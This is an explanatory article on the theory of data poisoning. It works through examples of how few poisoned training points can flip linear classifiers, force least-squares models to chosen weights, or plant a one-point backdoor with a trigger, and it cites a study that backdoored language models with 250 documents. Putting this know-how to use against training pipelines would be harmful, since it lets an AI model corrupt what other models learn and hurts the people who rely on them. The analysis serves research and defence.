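# How many poisoned points an attacker needs: data poisoning with unconstrained and with feasible inputs

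## How poisoned training points change a model, and how they are counted

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set, or alters some that are already there, so that a model trained on it makes errors that suit the attacker. This is possible wherever training data come from people the model's builder cannot vouch for. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical case, in which a spam filter learns from newly received mail and spammers can reduce its accuracy by packing their messages with harmless words. Large language models are also exposed, because their developers gather text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

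Published answers to how many poisoned points an attacker needs range from one to more than the number of honest points. These answers are mostly compatible, because they concern models with different training penalties and attackers under different limits, and the counts are not all of the same quantity. We can compare them using one equation, which holds at the trained model in every case.

### Training as loss minimisation

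A linear classifier with weight vector $w$ gives an input with feature vector $x$ the score $w^\top x$ and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the score. Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and its margin is $t = y\,w^\top x$. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side.

Training adjusts a model's weights to minimize the total penalty on the training examples. The loss function sets the penalty for each example. The three loss functions relevant here are the squared loss used in regression, the hinge loss used in support vector machines (SVMs), and the logistic loss used in logistic regression.

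| Loss function | Penalty on one example | Gradient with respect to $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | $\tfrac12(1-t)^2$ | $-(1-t)\,yx$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-t)$ | $-yx$ if $t<1$; $0$ if $t>1$ |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-t})$ | $-yx/(1+e^{t})$ |

(For labels of $\pm1$ the squared loss in the table equals the usual $\tfrac12(y-w^\top x)^2$. At $t=1$ the hinge loss has a corner, and any value between the two slopes counts as a gradient there.)

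The gradient holds one number per weight, the rate at which the penalty rises as that weight rises. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so each example determines both the direction and the size of its effect on them. In all three rows the gradient is $yx$ times a number that depends on the margin. An example's features therefore affect the gradient both through the margin and as a direct factor, so it matters a great deal where an attacker may put a point.

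Most training adds a regulariser, a penalty on large weights. The common choice is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, whose gradient is $\lambda w$.

### The zero-gradient condition

Take $n$ clean points and $m$ poisoned points, and let $\varepsilon = m/n$ be the poisoning fraction. Training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\ell \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

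At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the gradients cancel:

$$\bar g_{\text{clean}}(w) \;+\; \varepsilon\,\bar g_{\text{poisoned}}(w) \;+\; \lambda w \;=\; 0,$$

where each $\bar g$ is an average over the points of that kind. This is the zero-gradient condition. The three losses are convex, which means that they have no false minima, so the converse holds too: any $w$ that satisfies the condition is a solution of the training problem. With $\lambda>0$ it is the only one.

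An attacker who starts with a target model can put its weights into the equation, which avoids the awkward task of predicting what training will do with a given set of points. The first and last terms are then fixed, and the attacker has to find points whose gradients add up to the missing amount. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) defines a target model as reachable at a given poisoning fraction if some permitted set of poisoned points makes the total gradient zero. The paper keeps this definition for neural networks, but their losses are not convex, so a zero gradient is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient. A proof that no permitted points can balance the equation still rules the target out, but an attack that does balance it needs to be checked by retraining.

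Papers use different conventions, but the differences are mostly harmless. The formula above also covers a learner that averages over all $n+m$ points if $\lambda(1+\varepsilon)$ replaces $\lambda$. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) keeps the regulariser at $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ and multiplies the summed losses by a constant $C$. For the hinge loss, this makes $\lambda = 1/(nC)$, so a large $C$ means weak regularisation.

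### A thousand points on a line

A small example illustrates the condition and, later, other mechanisms. There are 1,000 clean points, each with a single feature $x$. Each point has either $x=1$ and label $+1$ or $x=-1$ and label $-1$, so label times feature is always 1. The model has one weight $w$ and no intercept, so every clean point has margin $w$. The model classifies all of them correctly if $w>0$ and all of them incorrectly if $w<0$.

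Without regularisation, $w=1$ minimises the squared loss on the clean data alone, and any $w \ge 1$ minimises the hinge loss. The logistic loss keeps falling as $w$ grows and never reaches a minimum, so logistic regression has a solution here only if $\lambda>0$.

Suppose the attacker's target is $w=-1$. At that value, the clean gradients add up to $-2{,}000$ under the squared loss, $-1{,}000$ under the hinge loss and about $-731$ under the logistic loss. The poisoned gradients must cancel this sum. A regulariser with $\lambda=0.1$ adds $n\lambda w=-100$, which they must also cancel.

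Now let the attacker try something crude and add 100 copies of the point $x=1$ with label $-1$. Under the squared loss each copy has gradient $w+1$, and the condition reads

$$1000\,(w-1) + 100\,(w+1) = 0,$$

which gives $w = 900/1100 \approx 0.82$. The model has moved, and the average loss on the clean points has gone from 0 to about 0.017, yet the model still classifies every clean point correctly. Damage to the loss and damage to accuracy are different things, and an attack can achieve a good deal of the first with none of the second.

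### What the attacker may do

In most of this literature, the attacker can only add points. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, compare this to having "append" permission on a file without "write" permission. Someone who sends traffic to a server can add to the data its detector learns from, but cannot edit existing records. Suya and colleagues exclude deletion for the same reason, since changing or removing honest examples typically requires administrative access.

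Suya and colleagues model the attack as a game adopted from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017). First, the clean training set is sampled. The attacker, who sees that set and knows the training procedure, picks a target model and then produces the poisoned points. Finally, the builder trains a model on the clean and poisoned points together.

Full knowledge of the clean data is a strong assumption, and Suya and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic in many settings. It is justified partly by Kerckhoffs's principle, which Kloft and Laskov invoke, that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. If an attacker with full knowledge needs at least 50 poisoned points, then so does any attacker who knows less, but a real attacker may need more than one point even where full knowledge makes one enough. The difference is sometimes small. Peinemann and colleagues study an attacker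 who never sees the individual clean points but knows how many there are and, along one direction in feature space, the mean and variance of their total length.

Attackers also have different goals. An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower accuracy on ordinary test data; NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it availability poisoning. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on chosen inputs or on a chosen group. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger, such as a patch on an image or a phrase in a prompt. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), gives similar definitions and notes that a backdoor attacker, unlike the other two, must also tamper with the test input to insert the trigger. The zero-gradient condition applies to all three goals because each corresponds to a set of acceptable target models,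 and the attack succeeds if the attacker can make training produce any model in that set.

The last part of the threat model is where the poisoned points may lie. In an unconstrained attack, they can have any features and labels, however far they are from the clean data. Otherwise, they must come from a feasible set, which may depend on which inputs are valid (such as pixel values between 0 and 1), who assigns the labels, or which points pass a filter. In the running example, the feasible set $|x|\le 1$ rules out $x=1{,}000$, which an unconstrained attacker could use.

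An early attack needed such a limit. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov moved an attack point step by step in whichever direction most increased the model's loss on held-out data. For a linear SVM that loss had no upper bound, so they confined the point to a box to keep it from moving outwards forever.

### Number, fraction and different points

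The phrase "how many points" can mean three things.

The amount of poison can be given as the number of poisoned points, $m$, or as a fraction. Lu and colleagues divide by the number of clean points, as the formulas above do, which gives $\varepsilon=m/n$. Other authors divide by the size of the whole training set, which gives $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With 30 poisoned points and 1,000 clean ones, the two fractions are 3% and 2.9%, so the choice hardly matters. With 1,000 poisoned points and the same clean data, they are 100% and 50%.

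Number and fraction part company as soon as the clean data grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in language models of several sizes with 250 documents each time. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Someone who tracked the fraction would conclude that the larger model was some twenty times easier to poison, and someone who tracked the number would see no difference. (The unit matters too: 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens.)

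The zero-gradient condition gives a rough guide to whether the number of poisoned points or their fraction is the better measure. If the average gradient of the clean data is not zero at a fixed target model, their total gradient there grows in proportion to $n$, and the poisoned points must cancel it. When the gradient of a single poisoned point is bounded, $m$ has to grow with $n$, so the fraction is the natural measure. When it is unbounded, a fixed number of poisoned points may be enough.

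The third count is the number of distinct points among the $m$. Training does not distinguish 100 copies of one point from 100 different points with the same gradient, so the attack on the running example could repeat one point 100 times. It used 100 poisoned points, a fraction of 10%, a share of 9.1%, and one distinct point. Using copies leaves the attacker fewer points to work out. Suya and colleagues build their poison one point at a time and retrain after each. When they added every point twice, on a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the attack's success rate fell by at most 0.7% for the same total number of points, and the running time roughly halved. Lu and colleagues note that two distinct points are often enough to produce a reachable model, but warn that this does not determine the fraction, because the attacker may have to repeat them many times. Copies are also an obvious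 thing for a defender to look for.

### From one attack point to a counting problem

According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack dates to 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Researchers began counting the points an attacker needs at about the same time. Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that raises an alarm when an input lies further than a radius $r$ from the mean of the data seen so far. The attacker adds points just inside that radius to drag the mean towards a malicious input. If the detector keeps every point, the $i$-th point shifts the mean by only $r/i$. The total shift then grows logarithmically with the number of points, so the number needed grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had found this in 2006 and took it as good news, but Kloft and Laskov showed that it depends on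 unlimited memory. If the detector uses a window of fixed length, each added point moves the mean by a constant amount, and the number needed grows only linearly.

Biggio and colleagues studied the problem in classifiers. They gave an image of a handwritten digit the wrong label and adjusted its pixels to do the most harm to an SVM trained on 100 images. In the runs they show, this one point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the wrong label alone did. Increases this large may not be typical, because the training sets were small and the results varied a lot between runs.

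That attack searched greedily, one point at a time. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, instead treated poisoning as a nested optimization problem, in which the attacker chooses the data that best serve its goal, given that the learner will fit its model to them. Such problems are hard in general, but for convex learners Mei and Zhu replaced the inner problem, training the model, with the condition that the gradient is zero at the best fit. Their attacker edits existing data and is penalized for the size of the edits, and how size is measured affects how many points the attack changes. In one example, they took a century of records of how many days a Wisconsin lake stayed frozen and looked for the smallest change that would hide the warming trend. When they measured size as the sum of the absolute changes, the best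 attack altered a single year.

Later work sought guarantees about what an attacker can and cannot achieve. Steinhardt and colleagues derived approximate upper bounds on the loss an attacker can inflict on a defender who removes outliers and then trains. Suya and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed to produce a given target model. Lu and colleagues found a threshold for the poisoned fraction, and this threshold can be computed without training a model.

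The latest theory does not use a target model and instead describes how performance on clean data declines as poison accumulates. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that in smooth problems the loss on clean data generally rises with the square of $\varepsilon$, the poisoned share of the whole training set. In the running example, with flipped copies and the squared loss, the clean loss is exactly twice the share squared. In their own language models, however, the damage followed a power law with a non-integer exponent. They trace such an exponent to data with many extreme values in a version of linear regression they can solve, and hypothesize that the same mechanism applies to language models.

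At the other extreme from these averages, Peinemann and colleagues hypothesize that an attacker with limited knowledge can plant a backdoor in any machine-learning model with one poisoned example, without significantly harming its ordinary performance. They call this the one-poison hypothesis and have proved it for linear regression and linear classification.

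## What one point can do when it may be placed anywhere

One poisoned point can do more than plant a backdoor. In the running example, it can make the model misclassify all 1,000 clean points if the attacker is allowed to place it far enough away.

### Distance in place of number

Suppose the attacker adds one point whose label times feature is $-X$, for instance $x=X$ with label $-1$. Its margin is $-Xw$, so under the logistic loss its gradient is $X/(1+e^{-Xw})$. Each clean point has gradient $-1/(1+e^{w})$. At $w=0$ both denominators equal 2, and the total slope is

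$$-\frac{1000}{2}+\frac{X}{2} \;=\; -500+\frac{X}{2}.$$

Because the loss is convex, we can tell from the sign of this slope which side of zero the minimum is on. When $X$ is below 1,000, the slope is negative, so training ends at a positive weight and the model classifies every clean point correctly. When $X$ exceeds 1,000, the slope is positive, so training ends at a negative weight and the model misclassifies every clean point.

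Under the hinge loss, all points have margin 0 at $w=0$, so each contributes its full gradient and the slope is $-1000+X$. The squared loss gives the same expression. The learned weight changes sign at the same distance, $X=1000$, under all three losses, because at $w=0$ each loss scales the product of label and feature by the same constant for every point, and the sign of the slope depends only on the sum of those products. A regulariser does not shift the threshold, since its gradient $\lambda w$ is zero at $w=0$.

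With $m$ poisoned points at distance $X$ the sum is $1000-mX$, and the classifier flips when $mX>1000$.

| Distance $X$ | Poisoned points needed | Poisoning fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 100.1% |
| 10 | 101 | 10.1% |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1% |
| just over 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Published answers range from one point to more points than there are in the clean data, and both extremes appear in this table. Only the permitted distance changes from row to row, while the data, the loss and the goal stay the same.

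Under the hinge loss, the weight stays at exactly 1 until $X$ reaches 1,000, then jumps to $-1/X$. Under the logistic loss, it falls gradually, from about 2.2 at $X=100$ to 0.01 at $X=500$ and $-0.00055$ at $X=2{,}000$. These negative weights are tiny, but their sign is enough to reduce accuracy on the clean points from 100% to zero. The logistic model misclassifies each clean point only narrowly, giving the true class a probability just under one half.

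Moving the point still further gains the attacker nothing. No single point can bring the logistic weight below about $-0.00056$, or the hinge weight below $-0.001$, because both losses contribute almost no gradient once the model fits the poisoned point. An attacker with one point therefore cannot reach the target $w=-1$ under either loss, but can still flip the classifier.

### Least squares and the breakdown point

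In regression the label is a number that the model has to predict, and an attacker who controls it has much more power. The squared loss is $\tfrac12(y-wx)^2$, with gradient $(wx-y)x$. At the target $w=-1$, a single poisoned point with $x=1$ and $y=-2001$ has gradient $(-1+2001)\times 1=2{,}000$. This cancels the clean data's total gradient of $-2{,}000$, so training produces exactly $w=-1$.

This point has the same feature value as many clean points, and only its response is extreme. The attacker can also make both coordinates moderately unusual instead of making one extreme, since any point with $y=-x-2000/x$ has the required gradient. For example, at $x\approx 44.7$, $y\approx-89.4$, neither coordinate is in the thousands and the result is still exactly $-1$.

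For a general target $w^*$ and $x=1$, the required response is $y=1001\,w^*-1000$. Lowering the response by another 1,001 lowers the weight by another 1, without limit. Lu and colleagues prove that, in any number of dimensions, an attacker who can choose any features and responses can make least squares reach every target at every poisoning fraction above zero, with or without a regulariser. This works because the gradients of possible poisoned points fill the whole space, so some point cancels whatever gradient remains from the clean data and the regulariser.

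In robust statistics, the breakdown point measures this weakness. It is the smallest share of bad observations that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For least squares on the running example it is one in 1,001, and it shrinks towards zero as clean data accumulate. Other estimators of $w$ have much higher breakdown points. One is the median of the ratios $y/x$, which are 1 for all the clean points and $-2{,}001$ for the poisoned one. The median is still 1, and the attacker would need at least 1,000 poisoned points to move it. Lu and colleagues connect their reachability condition to the breakdown point.

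The breakdown point concerns the size of the parameters, which can be a poor guide to accuracy. When one distant point flips the hinge-loss classifier, the weight moves only from 1 to about $-0.001$. The classifier is then wrong about every clean point, but the estimate has not broken down in the statistician's sense because it moved so little.

The free response is essential to the exact attack. If labels must be $+1$ or $-1$, the point $x=X$ with label $-1$ gives

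$$w=\frac{1000-X}{1000+X^2}$$

under the squared loss. This too turns negative when $X$ passes 1,000, but it never falls below about $-0.00025$. A distant point with a modest label holds the weight close to zero, since any larger weight would give that point an enormous score and hence an enormous penalty.

### Exact control with full knowledge of the data

In the least-squares attack, one point cancels the gradients of all the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the same thing for distributed training, in which many machines, called workers, each compute a gradient and a server combines them. They considered "Byzantine" workers, which may send anything at all. Suppose the server forms a weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the vectors it receives, with no weight equal to zero. A single Byzantine worker that knows the other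 vectors can make the result equal any chosen vector $U$ by sending

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}U-\sum_{i<n}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i .$$

Ordinary averaging is a weighted sum of this kind. If 1,000 workers hold one clean point each and the current weight is $-1$, each sends a gradient of $-2$ under the squared loss. If one more worker sends 2,000, the average is zero and the weight does not change. The server could set the bad worker's $\lambda$ to zero, but, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, it would first have to identify that worker.

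A data poisoner is more restricted than a Byzantine worker. The poisoner can send only gradients that some data point produces, and has to fix the point before training begins. For linear regression, *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gets around these restrictions with gradient inversion, which constructs a point that has any desired gradient $g$ at a target model $w^*$. The point has features $g$ and response $w^{*\top}g-1$. The target model's prediction exceeds that response by 1, so the point's gradient is $1\times g$. In the running example $g=2{,}000$, which gives $x=2000$, $y=-2001$, another point on the curve above. One point can therefore make any chosen model the least-squares solution, whatever the clean data are.

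Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, but the result is wrong there. The proposed point has features $g/\sigma(w^{*\top}g)$ and the label of the negative class, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Its gradient is not $g$ in general, because the loss evaluates $\sigma$ at the new point's score, which differs from $w^{*\top}g$. A better formula would make the claim true for only some targets, because Lu and colleagues show that under the logistic loss the product of the target's weights with any point's gradient cannot fall below about $-0.28$. To reach $w=-1$ in the running example, the attacker would need a single gradient of $+731$, for which that product is $-731$.

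Hoang also notes that, where the attack otherwise works, limiting the range of the features stops it. If features are bounded, as pixel values are between 0 and 255, one point can no longer supply an arbitrary gradient.

Exact control also requires exact knowledge of the clean gradients, although small errors do little harm to the attack in least squares. If the attacker in the running example believed there were 900 clean points instead of 1,000, they would submit $y=-1801$ instead of $-2001$. Training would then give $w\approx-0.80$, which misses the target but still misclassifies everything.

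Neural networks are harder to control because their losses are non-convex. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, nevertheless applied gradient inversion to them in a worst-case setting. They reconstructed data points from malicious gradients and reduced networks to random-level performance by poisoning as little as 1% of the data, though this is still many more points than one.

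### A backdoor from one point without seeing the data

The attack by Peinemann and colleagues requires far less knowledge but does not control the whole model. The 2025 version of their work assumed that the attacker knows the mean and variance. The 2026 revision replaces these with a few coarse facts: the model type and training algorithm, the number $n$ of clean points, an upper bound $R$ on the length of every clean point, the constant $C$ that multiplies the losses, and a range $[-B,B]$ that contains the model's scores on clean inputs.

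The attacker draws a random direction, places one point $x_p$ at distance $r$ along it, and labels it $+1$. The builder trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss on all the data. Later, to have an input $x$ classified as $+1$, the attacker submits $x+Bx_p$ instead.

This attack uses a random direction where the earlier attacks used knowledge of the data. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, and usually to every vector in a long list. Let $\tau'$ be an upper bound on the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the poisoned point and each clean point. With 1,000 clean points and 2,000 features, $\tau'=0.1$ holds for all the clean points with a probability of about 99%. With only 50 features, the same probability requires $\tau'\approx0.58$.

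Given such a bound, the attack succeeds if

$$r>\tfrac12\left(n\tau'R+\sqrt{n^2\tau'^2R^2+\tfrac4C}\right).$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that training ended at weights $w$ which give the poisoned point a score below 1. The hinge loss would then still be pulling on the model with gradient $-Cx_p$. Now measure the total gradient along the direction of the poisoned point, by taking its inner product with $x_p$. Three terms contribute:

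- the poisoned point contributes $-Cr^2$;
- the clean points contribute at most $Cn\tau'Rr$, even if every one of them pulls the opposite way as hard as the angle bound allows;
- the regulariser contributes $w^\top x_p$, which is below 1 by assumption.

If $r$ satisfies the inequality, the sum is negative, so the total gradient is not zero and training cannot have ended there. The trained model must therefore give the poisoned point a score of at least 1.

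The poisoned point's term grows with $r^2$ because the point's length affects both its gradient and its own score. The opposing effect of the clean points grows only with $r$, so the poisoned point's term always exceeds it if the point is long enough. Adding the trigger to an input then raises its score by at least $B$, so an input with a score of at least $-B$ ends at zero or above.

For $n=1{,}000$, $R=1$, $\tau'=0.1$ and $C=1$, the required length is about 100, a hundred times the radius of the clean data. The term with $C$ has little effect at these values. At a fixed $\tau'$ the length grows in proportion to $n$, so with a larger clean data set the attacker still needs only one point but must place it further out. More features help the attacker because they can lower $\tau'$. If $\tau'$ falls to 0.01, a length of about 10 is enough. In one dimension every direction is parallel to the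 data, so $\tau'$ is 1 and the formula gives a length just over 1,000, the same distance as in the one-point flip.

The version for linear regression has the same structure. The gradient of the squared loss shrinks as the poisoned point's score approaches its label, so the theorem allows a shortfall $\varphi$. With $B=1$, $\varphi=0.5$ and the other values as before, the required length is about 400. The attacker also needs to query the trained model to scale the trigger for each input, and can then obtain the prediction $B$ exactly.

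Peinemann and colleagues extend the argument to networks of rectified linear units, a standard kind of neural network, assuming that the layers are wide and the weights stay close to their random starting values. They show that if a poisoned point is long enough, its score keeps rising during training until it is near the point's label. This theorem covers only the poisoned point, while the theorems for linear models also cover ordinary inputs with the trigger added.

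### When the clean data leave a direction unused

Whether a single poisoned point leaves ordinary performance intact depends on what the clean data do along its direction.

Suppose the running example has a second feature that is 0 in every clean point, and the model is trained with the hinge loss and $C=1$. Training on the clean data alone gives weights $(1,0)$. The attacker adds one point with features $(0,1)$ and label $+1$. The clean points' losses don't depend on the second weight, so only the regulariser penalises increasing it, and training sets it to 1. The first weight is still 1, and the model still classifies all the clean points correctly. But raising the second feature of the input $(-1,0)$, which has score $-1$, above 1 now changes its class.

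This poisoned point is not longer than the clean ones. The attacker would need a longer point to outweigh clean data along its direction, but here the clean data have no component in that direction. Peinemann and colleagues prove that whenever this holds, the training problem splits into two separate problems. The poisoned model then makes the same predictions on clean inputs as a model trained without the poison, and a poisoned point longer than $1/\sqrt C$ is enough to plant the backdoor.

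For other directions, they guarantee only that the risk on clean data is at most $n/(n-1)$ times the risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Risk here is the average discrepancy between a trained model and the best possible one. For $n=1{,}000$ the factor is only 1.001, but the bound is of little use if the risk on the mixture is high. In the one-dimensional example, a random direction is a random sign, so half the time the attack produces the flip and the model is wrong about every clean point. The bound still holds, because the model does equally badly on the mixture.

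The experiments in the 2025 version used directions close to the harmless case. For each of four data sets, Peinemann and colleagues placed one poisoned point along the direction in which the data vary least. They set $C=1$ and used five random splits, each time training on half of the data set and testing on the other half.

| Data set and task | Length of poisoned point | Clean test data, without → with poison | Test data with trigger, without → with poison |
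|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons: motor impairment from voice recordings | 1 | squared error 0.165 → 0.166 | squared error from attacker's label 3.852 → 0.000 |
| Spambase: spam from word counts | 10 | accuracy 82.89% → 81.81% | given attacker's label 18.33% → 100% |
| Phishing: fraudulent sites from website metadata | 10 | accuracy 92.47% → 92.37% | given attacker's label 0.02% → 100% |

The backdoor also worked on the fourth data set, Abalone, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish. The poisoned point there had length 1. A further test added a feature that was always zero in the clean data, as in the example above. On 100 random test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions agreed to two decimal places.

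These lengths are far below the hundred or so that the later theorem requires in a random direction. The theorem covers the worst case, in which all the clean points counteract the poisoned point at once, while the clean data in the experiments barely counteracted it. But an attacker needs the data, or a good sample from the same source, to find the direction of least variation. The experiments therefore support the claim that one short point is enough for an attacker who has such data. They do not test the random-direction attack, which requires less knowledge but a longer point.

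The trigger is a further limitation because it is at least as large as the poison. In the theorem it has length $Br$, so with $B=1$ and $r=100$ the attacker has to submit an input about a hundred times longer than any clean one. A change of that size can alter a prediction without any poisoning. For example, if a clean linear model has 2,000 features and a weight vector of length 1, a trigger of length 100 in a random direction shifts its scores by an amount with a standard deviation of about 2.2. For roughly one direction in three, the shift raises an input's score from $-1$ to above zero. The Spambase results show the same effect. Clean models gave the attacker's label to 18.33% of triggered messages on average, with a standard deviation of 36.65 points over the five splits. Those figures would result if the trigger worked on about 92% of messages in one split and on none in the other four.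 The poisoned point makes the trigger reliable, so the attacker no longer depends on a lucky direction.

Peinemann and colleagues do not study whether a defender would notice the poisoned point. Its length is only 1 or 10, but the clean data vary so little in the chosen directions that it lies about 58 standard deviations out on Phishing, 100 on Abalone, 500 on Spambase and several hundred thousand on Parkinsons. A filter that checked only overall length might let such a point through, but one that scaled each direction by its spread would find it easily.

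## How the shape of the loss sets the fraction an attacker needs

One distant point can reverse the logistic classifier in the running example, but it cannot move the weight to the target $w=-1$. To reach that target, the attacker needs 2,626 points, more than two and a half times the number of clean points, and placing them differently does not lower that number. Lu and colleagues derive this limit, and the corresponding limits for other linear models, from the shape of the loss function.

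### Deriving the threshold

Leave out the regulariser and write $g$ for the average clean gradient at the target $w$. The zero-gradient condition becomes

$$g+\varepsilon\,\bar g_{\text{poisoned}}=0 .$$

This is one equation per weight, so a spam filter with 5,000 features has 5,000 of them. Taking the inner product with $w$ leaves a single equation:

$$\langle w,g\rangle+\varepsilon\,\langle w,\bar g_{\text{poisoned}}\rangle=0 .$$

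Suppose the loss is a function $\ell(t)$ of the margin $t = y\,w^\top x$. A point's gradient with respect to $w$ is then $\ell'(t)\,yx$, and the inner product of that gradient with $w$ is $t\,\ell'(t)$. This inner product depends on a poisoned point only through its margin under the target model, however many features the point has.

Let $a$ be the lowest value that $t\,\ell'(t)$ takes at any margin. The average over the poisoned points cannot fall below $a$, so they can cancel a positive $\langle w,g\rangle$ only if

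$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\frac{\langle w,g\rangle}{-a}.$$

This $\tau$ is the reachability threshold. Below it, no set of poisoned points makes training produce $w$, wherever the points lie.

The numerator is the rate at which the average clean loss rises as all the target's weights are scaled up by the same factor. Every clean point that the target misclassifies adds to this rate, and confident mistakes add most. The denominator is the most that one poisoned point can offset. Under the hinge and logistic losses, the slope $\ell'(t)$ is never positive, so $t\,\ell'(t)$ is negative only when the margin $t$ is positive. A poisoned point therefore helps the attacker only if the target classifies it correctly according to the label the attacker gave it.

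If $\langle w,g\rangle$ is negative, training on the clean data would make the weights larger, and the attacker only has to stop that growth. One point far enough on the wrong side can do this, because $t\,\ell'(t)$ grows without limit as the margin falls. The threshold is therefore zero. Under the logistic loss, one point at distance $X\approx378$ holds the weight in the running example at exactly 0.5. The model becomes less confident but still classifies every clean point correctly.

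The condition that gives $\tau$ requires cancelling only one inner product, which is a much weaker requirement in general than cancelling a whole gradient. Lu and colleagues conclude that the condition is nevertheless sufficient as well as necessary for linear models with $\langle w,g\rangle\neq0$ when the attacker can place points freely. Such an attacker can put every poisoned point on the line through the origin in the direction of $g$, at whatever distance gives the desired margin. Each poisoned gradient is then a multiple of $g$, so cancelling the component along $w$ cancels the whole gradient. If the attacker can't place points freely, the condition is still necessary, but the true requirement may be higher.

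Lu and colleagues object that Suya and colleagues' earlier lower bound may be hard to compute even for logistic regression, whereas computing $\tau$ takes one pass over the clean data. Before trying to construct any poison, they use $\tau$ to discard candidate targets whose threshold exceeds the attacker's budget.

### One target under different losses

For the logistic loss, $-a$ is the maximum of $t/(1+e^t)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(t-1)e^t=1$, which holds at $t\approx1.278$. The maximum is $t-1=W(1/e)\approx0.278$, where the Lambert function $W$ is defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)}=z$.

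At $w=-1$ each clean point has gradient $-0.731$, so $\langle w,g\rangle=0.731$ and $\tau=0.731/0.278\approx2.63$.

A poisoned point's gradient is largest at a finite distance because moving the point further out has two opposing effects. It enlarges the features, which multiply the gradient, but the target model also fits the point better, and the slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the fit improves. For the target $w=-1$, the gradient is largest at $X\approx1.28$, barely outside the clean data. At $X=10$ the gradient is only 0.00045, and the attacker would need about 1.6 million copies of the point.

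The same calculation for other losses gives the following thresholds, all for the target $w=-1$. (The exponential loss, $e^{-t}$, is the one behind the boosting algorithm AdaBoost.)

| Loss | Lowest value of $t\,\ell'(t)$ | Margin where it occurs | $\langle w,g\rangle$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $-1$ | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Logistic | $-0.278$ | 1.28 | 0.731 | 2.63 | 2,626 |
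| Exponential | $-1/e\approx-0.368$ | 1 | $e\approx2.718$ | $e^2\approx7.39$ | 7,390 |
| Squared, labels $\pm1$ | $-0.25$ | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Squared, free response | no lower limit | – | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With the hinge loss, 1,000 flipped copies of the clean points balance the equation, but every weight from $-1$ to 1 then has the same total loss. One more copy makes $-1$ the only solution.

With the squared loss and labels of $\pm1$, the attacker does best with points at half the clean distance. Each has gradient $\tfrac14$ at the target model, $w=-1$, so 8,000 of them cancel the clean points' total gradient of $-2{,}000$. Flipped copies at full distance can't cancel it, however many the attacker adds, because the target model fits them perfectly and their gradient there is zero.

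The last two rows use the same loss on the same data. In regression, a point with prediction $s$ and response $y$ contributes $s(s-y)$, and an attacker who can choose $y$ freely can make this as negative as necessary. With fixed labels, the squared loss has the highest threshold in the table. Lu and colleagues tested the regression case on synthetic two-dimensional Gaussian data, and their attack reached its target at every poisoning fraction they tried. It had to place the poisoned points further from the data as the fraction got smaller.

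The order of the losses in the table depends on the target, so it should not be read as a ranking by robustness. At $w=-3$, the threshold is about 164 for the exponential loss and 48 for the squared loss, because the exponential loss penalises confident mistakes so steeply. One distant enough point still reverses the classifier under every loss in the table.

### The size of a target and its direction

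Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, remark that attackers who could place points anywhere would generally need "very few poisoned points" against SVMs and logistic regression. Lu and colleagues study the same models, also with unconstrained points, and find that an attacker can need more poisoned points than there are clean ones. Both results are right because they are for attackers with different goals.

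A target model is a particular vector of weights, and $\tau$ applies to that vector, length included. A linear classifier's accuracy depends only on the vector's direction, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the sign of every score unchanged. In the running example every negative weight gives an accuracy of 0%, but the number of points needed to produce it varies enormously. For the logistic loss:

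| Target $w$ | Accuracy on clean points | Probability given to the true class | Points needed | Distance $X$ of those points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0% | 26.9% | 2,626 | 1.25 |
| $-0.1$ | 0% | 47.5% | 189 | 12 |
| $-0.001$ | 0% | 49.98% | 2 | 815 |
| $-0.0005$ | 0% | 49.99% | 1 | 1,630 |

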